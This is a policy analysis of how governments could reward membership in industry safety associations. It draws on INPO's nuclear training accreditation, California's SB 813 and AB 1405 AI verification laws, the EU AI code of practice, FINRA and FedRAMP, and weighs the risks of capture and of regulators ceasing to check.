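An association that warns every developer about urgent dangers needs other ways to keep its members. Governments could help by inspecting approved companies less often, protecting them in court or buying from them first. Governments can withdraw these rewards from a company without withholding safety information from it.

If the association gave urgent warnings and hazardous material to nonmembers too, the hypothetical company from earlier would be $2 million a year better off outside it. But if only members could win government contracts, and those contracts brought the company an extra $5 million a year in profit, leaving would again cost it $3 million a year.

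### How accreditation satisfies the regulator

The NRC requires American nuclear operators to train their staff systematically, and it accepts INPO-managed accreditation as meeting that requirement. INPO could not offer this benefit without the regulator's agreement.

A station first evaluates its own training programmes, with help from INPO's staff. A team from INPO and the industry then visits, and the National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit each programme. According to INPO, at most two of the board's five sitting members may represent utilities. INPO draws the board from a pool that also includes people from colleges, people from industrial training outside nuclear power and people nominated by the NRC. The board can defer or withdraw accreditation or put a programme on probation, and each programme's accreditation comes up for renewal every four years.

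The arrangement goes back to the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, in which Congress told the NRC to issue regulations or "other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance" on training. In March 1985 the NRC published a policy statement endorsing INPO's accreditation programme. As the Department of Justice later told the Supreme Court, the agency put off writing a rule for at least two years so the industry could try to meet the Act's goals without one.

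INPO then had to get utilities through the process quickly. An NRC history records that within five months it had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites, an average of about four per site, while the policy statement covered ten categories of staff. INPO's president, Zack Pate, warned that utilities that missed the deadlines would be named publicly and "suffer considerable public embarrassment". INPO normally keeps a plant's results private, so it presumably made this threat because it took the prospect of regulation very seriously.

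### Public Citizen v. NRC

Public Citizen, a consumer group, went to court because the policy statement was not binding. Chief Judge Wald (1990) described the question as whether the NRC had to issue mandatory requirements or could just encourage utilities to follow its policy. On 17 April 1990 the D.C. Circuit ruled against the agency. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (1990), the court held that a statement with nonmandatory elements did not satisfy the Act. The full court declined to rehear the case, and the Supreme Court rejected an industry group's petition in November.

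The ruling depended on the wording of one statute, so it doesn't stop regulators from using voluntary schemes in general. It did not depend on the quality of INPO's training. The NRC had studied the programme for two years and found it effective, but a utility could have ignored the policy statement without breaking the law. The ruling suggests that a regulator should impose the duty itself and rely on the industry body only to check that companies meet it.

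The NRC did roughly that in 1993. *Implementation of Commission Action* (Bahadur, 1993), an NRC memorandum, encloses the final rule, known as 10 CFR 50.120. Every operator must have a training programme based on a "systems approach", which has five elements:

1. Work out what each job requires and what training people need for it.
2. Turn those needs into learning objectives.
3. Design the training and carry it out.
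4. Evaluate the trainees.
5. Evaluate the programme itself and revise it.

The rule followed INPO's programme closely. It covered the same jobs, and the NRC renamed one category to match INPO's label. Nearly all of the 30 people and organisations that commented on the draft came from the nuclear industry. Some complained that an NRC inspection procedure required more analysis of each job than accreditation did, so the agency revised the procedure to make clear that it wanted no extra analysis. Public Citizen had won a binding rule, but accredited plants had to change very little.

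### What an unaccredited operator would do

An operator without accreditation would have the same five duties and would have to show the NRC directly that it met them. It could buy courses from a supplier, but it would have to check for itself that they suited its plant. NRC inspectors would presumably apply the agency's own training criteria in detail.

Licensing staff would also take more work. Under another NRC rule, 10 CFR 55.31, people who apply to operate a reactor must normally give details of their training. The NRC may instead accept a certificate that they completed an approved programme based on the systems approach. A company that had lost accreditation would need to get its own programme approved or supply the details for each applicant.

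If this took five extra employees at $200,000 each, it would cost $1 million a year, about a third of what INPO's members paid on average in 2007. Regulatory deference of this kind makes leaving more expensive, but it would not cover the cost of membership by itself.

Scott Morris, the former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency had "delegated some of its regulatory authority, so to speak", to INPO. That slightly overstates it, because the NRC still sets the requirement and can inspect any plant's training. NRC's *Task HF2* describes how its observers accompany INPO's teams to see whether they review programmes thoroughly, and watch the board make its decisions. The two organisations work under a memorandum of agreement, renewed in December 2022, and hold public meetings about accreditation, including one in June 2025 listed in NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2025).

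### The inspection cuts of 2026

The NRC has recently come to rely even more on the industry. On 25 March 2026 it voted to cut back its baseline inspections, the routine checks that every plant receives. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the vote, together with changes made in 2025 and proposed changes to security inspections, will reduce baseline inspection hours by 38%.

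Engineering inspection hours may fall by much more. NRC staff had proposed a combined inspection every year, which would have cut the yearly average from 280 hours to 175. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the Commission, at the urging of its chairman, Ho Nieh, approved the inspection only every three years. If each one still takes 175 hours, the yearly average will fall 79%, to about 58 hours.

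Nieh said in an NRC press release that the changes reflected the industry's high level of safety performance. Camacho reports that Nieh has also justified the cuts by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. He called INPO's assessments "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

Some of the agency's staff disagreed. One told CNN that NRC inspectors had found problems the plants had missed, including significant ones. An internal document that CNN saw before the vote proposed cutting emergency preparedness inspections by 56% and security inspections by 48%. *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture* (Camacho, 2026) also reported warnings from staff and former officials. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) supports a faster and more efficient NRC, but cautions that reform must not damage public confidence in the agency's independence.

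The plants achieved their good record while the NRC was inspecting them more, so it is weaker evidence for the cuts than it looks. INPO also draws some of its influence from the NRC. It has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and the threat of doing so is less effective if the NRC has fewer people to follow up. In favour of the cuts, the NRC still has resident inspectors at the plants, and the time saved could go to the equipment that matters most.

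The inspection cuts give utilities almost no reason to belong to INPO. Every plant gets the lighter schedule, so a utility that left INPO would keep it unless the NRC decided otherwise. Accreditation works better in this respect because the board can withdraw it from a single station. The NRC could similarly reduce inspections only at plants whose INPO results it had seen and accepted. New reactor companies that see little reason to join might then have a stronger one.

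### What California gives verified developers

California's governor signed two AI laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a category of approved assessors called independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Early drafts of SB 813 would have given developers a substantial reward for submitting to assessment.

The first version of SB 813 would have protected a developer from civil liability for harms caused by a certified model, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A few weeks later, the protection had become a rebuttable presumption, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would have assumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. In October 2025, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, the bill's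 sponsor, planned to change the type of protection again.

Under the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a developer's audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit over harm. The developer can therefore tell the court about the audit, and the court can decide that it wasn't enough.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $50 million a year. If the presumption would save it 40% of that and the right to mention an audit would save it 5%, the reward shrank from $20 million a year to $2.5 million.

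| Version of SB 813 | Protection | Yearly value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Immunity from civil liability | 50 |
| May 2025 | Presumption of reasonable care | 20 |
| As signed, September 2026 | Audit counts as evidence | 2.5 |

If verification and the improvements it led to cost $10 million a year, the developer would have taken part under either early version but not under the final one. An audit could even hurt the developer in court if it had ignored the auditor's findings.

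There were good reasons to drop immunity. People harmed by a certified model would have lost their claims even if the certifier had made a mistake, and developers would have had a strong incentive to seek a lenient certifier. But the legislature replaced immunity with very little. SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier, and the state must announce that it endorses no AI system. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sen. McNerney's office, but the state agency in charge has another year to decide how organisations can apply to become verifiers.

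AB 1405 gives the audited company no direct reward. From January 2029, under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. They must describe each audit's limits as well as its results, and keep their records for ten years. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules. A developer may gain indirectly if customers and insurers trust a registered auditor's report more.

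### Could an association be the verifier?

An association built like INPO would have trouble qualifying under these laws. INPO's members elect its board, and when California decides whether to approve a verifier, it must consider whether the verifier is free from the control of the companies it assesses.

AB 1405 also prevents auditors from judging their own work. If an association's experts helped a developer design its safeguards, the association could not then audit those safeguards. It also could not assign anyone to an audit who had held a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months. A more general rule excludes auditors whose business or employment ties would be expected to impair their objectivity, which might rule out reviewers on loan from a rival.

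INPO both helps and evaluates plants, roles that California wants to separate. In a compromise based on the Accrediting Board, an association could run the support missions and exchange of incident reports itself, and leave official approval to a separate board with a majority of outsiders. The association would have to make sure that the board's staff didn't also work for the members.

The reward would be larger if an audit were compulsory. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an Illinois bill that would make developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue pay for an independent audit every year. By then, the legislature had passed the bill and the governor had signalled he would sign it. A draft federal bill would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year.

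If such an audit cost $4 million and a review through the association could replace it, members would save up to $4 million a year without needing a court to excuse them from anything. Accreditation for nuclear plants works similarly, in that the law imposes the duty and the industry's scheme offers a convenient way to meet it.

### The European code of practice

The European Union has made a similar offer to companies that sell general-purpose AI models. Its AI Act requires them to document their models and, for the most capable ones, to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how to do this.

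Under Article 53 of the Act, a developer may rely on the code to show that it complies until the EU publishes formal technical standards. A developer that doesn't follow the code must show that its own methods are adequate. In its guidelines, the European Commission tells these developers to expect more requests for information, since regulators will know less about how they work.

Signing may also reduce a fine, because the Commission must take account of commitments the developer made under the code when it sets the amount. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. But signing gives no immunity, and it does not create a legal presumption that the signatory complies. The Act reserves that presumption for companies that follow the formal standards.

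This modest offer attracted most of the leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The duties applied to all of them whether or not they signed, so signing mostly gave signatories a clearer way to comply. Some may also have signed to avoid looking uncooperative.

Developers sign the code individually, so it gives them no reason to join an association. That would change if the Commission accepted an association's reviews as evidence that a member had kept its commitments.

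### Membership as a condition of doing business

American stockbrokers have a much stronger reason to belong to their industry's regulator. Federal law requires most firms that trade securities with the public to join a registered association, in practice FINRA, and expulsion can put a firm out of business. In the condition for staying, *o* is then close to zero, and the firm also loses the profits it could earn only as a member.

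The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can review its punishments. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the same court that ruled against the NRC in 1990 held at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Leaving the final decision to a private body becomes harder as companies lose more by being expelled.

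FINRA's main power over its members comes from a law that makes membership compulsory. Without a similar law, a developer could leave the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and continue to sell its models. Proposals to copy FINRA for AI often focus instead on its structure, in which industry pays for expert rule-makers under government supervision.

### Authorisation to sell to government

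Governments can give companies a reason to seek approval, without banning anyone from the market, by buying only from approved suppliers. One of the three schemes that Mitch and colleagues set out at RAND, an American research organisation, rewards companies that protect their AI models well by authorising them to sell to government. This puts more pressure on companies than their industry-run certificate, which a company can easily do without, but less than FINRA's membership rule, because a developer that disliked the terms could still sell to private customers.

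The US government already buys cloud computing this way. Before 2011, each federal agency checked the security of a cloud service for itself, so a company that sold to ten agencies might go through ten reviews. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) introduced a common process. An approved assessor tests the service against a standard list of security controls, and an agency decides whether to authorise it. Other agencies can then reuse the results. Agencies are supposed to buy cloud services that have completed the process, so a supplier gains access to the market and avoids repeated reviews.

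GAO, the auditor for Congress, found in 2019 that FedRAMP authorisations at 24 agencies had risen from 390 to 926 in about two years. Some of the growth must have come from agencies moving more work to the cloud, and GAO had no similar buyers without the requirement to compare them with. It also found that 15 of the 24 agencies still used some services that FedRAMP hadn't authorised, which gave suppliers less reason to pay for approval.

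The same weakness could affect AI. Suppose a developer makes $10 million a year in profit from selling AI models to a government. If the government strictly requires approval, losing it costs the developer all $10 million. If approval only helps to decide close contests, and a developer without it loses a tenth of those sales, the loss is $1 million a year. That is less than the $7 million a year that membership costs the invented company.

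Federal sales may also matter less to the largest developers than to ordinary software suppliers. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even the full amount would be small compared with their other sales. The requirement would have more effect if banks and hospitals asked for the same approval, as private buyers sometimes do once a government standard exists.

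A preference would also have to depend on approval from the association itself. If any competent auditor could provide the approval, a developer could get it without joining. Requiring the association's approval would give members a strong reason to stay, but it would also give rivals a much stronger competition-law case against the association.

### Capture, small developers and weaker oversight

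Official rewards make an association's rules close to law, and the companies that write those rules may write them to suit themselves. The NRC's training rule shows how this can happen without obvious misconduct. The agency took comments almost entirely from the industry and ended up with the industry's own scheme. That scheme seems to have been good, but an AI association's standards would have no track record when a government first decided whether to adopt them.

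A government can reduce the risk by approving the standards itself, as the SEC does with FINRA's. It can also forbid verifiers to make payment conditional on what they find, as SB 813 does while letting them charge developers market rates. Verifiers would still have some reason to be lenient, since a strict one may not be hired again.

Approval would burden small companies more than large ones. GAO reported in 2024 that the estimated cost of seeking a FedRAMP authorisation ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. A cost of $3 million is 0.03% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $30 million. Auditors may also be scarce. Business groups quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis called today's AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent", and large developers could book the few good auditors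 first.

Governments could limit the most demanding requirements to the most capable models, subsidise the first review, or let a small supplier use an approval that a larger partner already holds. Each option has drawbacks. The first, for example, requires someone to measure how capable each model is.

Developers of open models can't monitor everyone who runs their models or withdraw a dangerous version, so a standard that requires either will exclude them whatever their size. A buyer could instead approve the complete service, including the company that runs the model and the safeguards around it. This would work for a government office that uses an open model through a cloud provider, but it would do nothing about copies that other people run themselves. That may be a good reason to treat some open models more strictly.

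The remaining worry is that officials will stop checking. An agency with a tight budget may accept the association's approval and move its own experts to other work. After a few years, it may have nobody left who can tell whether the approval means much. For training, the NRC partly guards against this by having observers watch INPO's teams at work. A government that rewarded AI developers for membership could also pick a few approved companies at random each year and inspect them fully. If its inspectors regularly found serious problems that the association had missed, the government could suspend the reward for everyone until the reviews improved.
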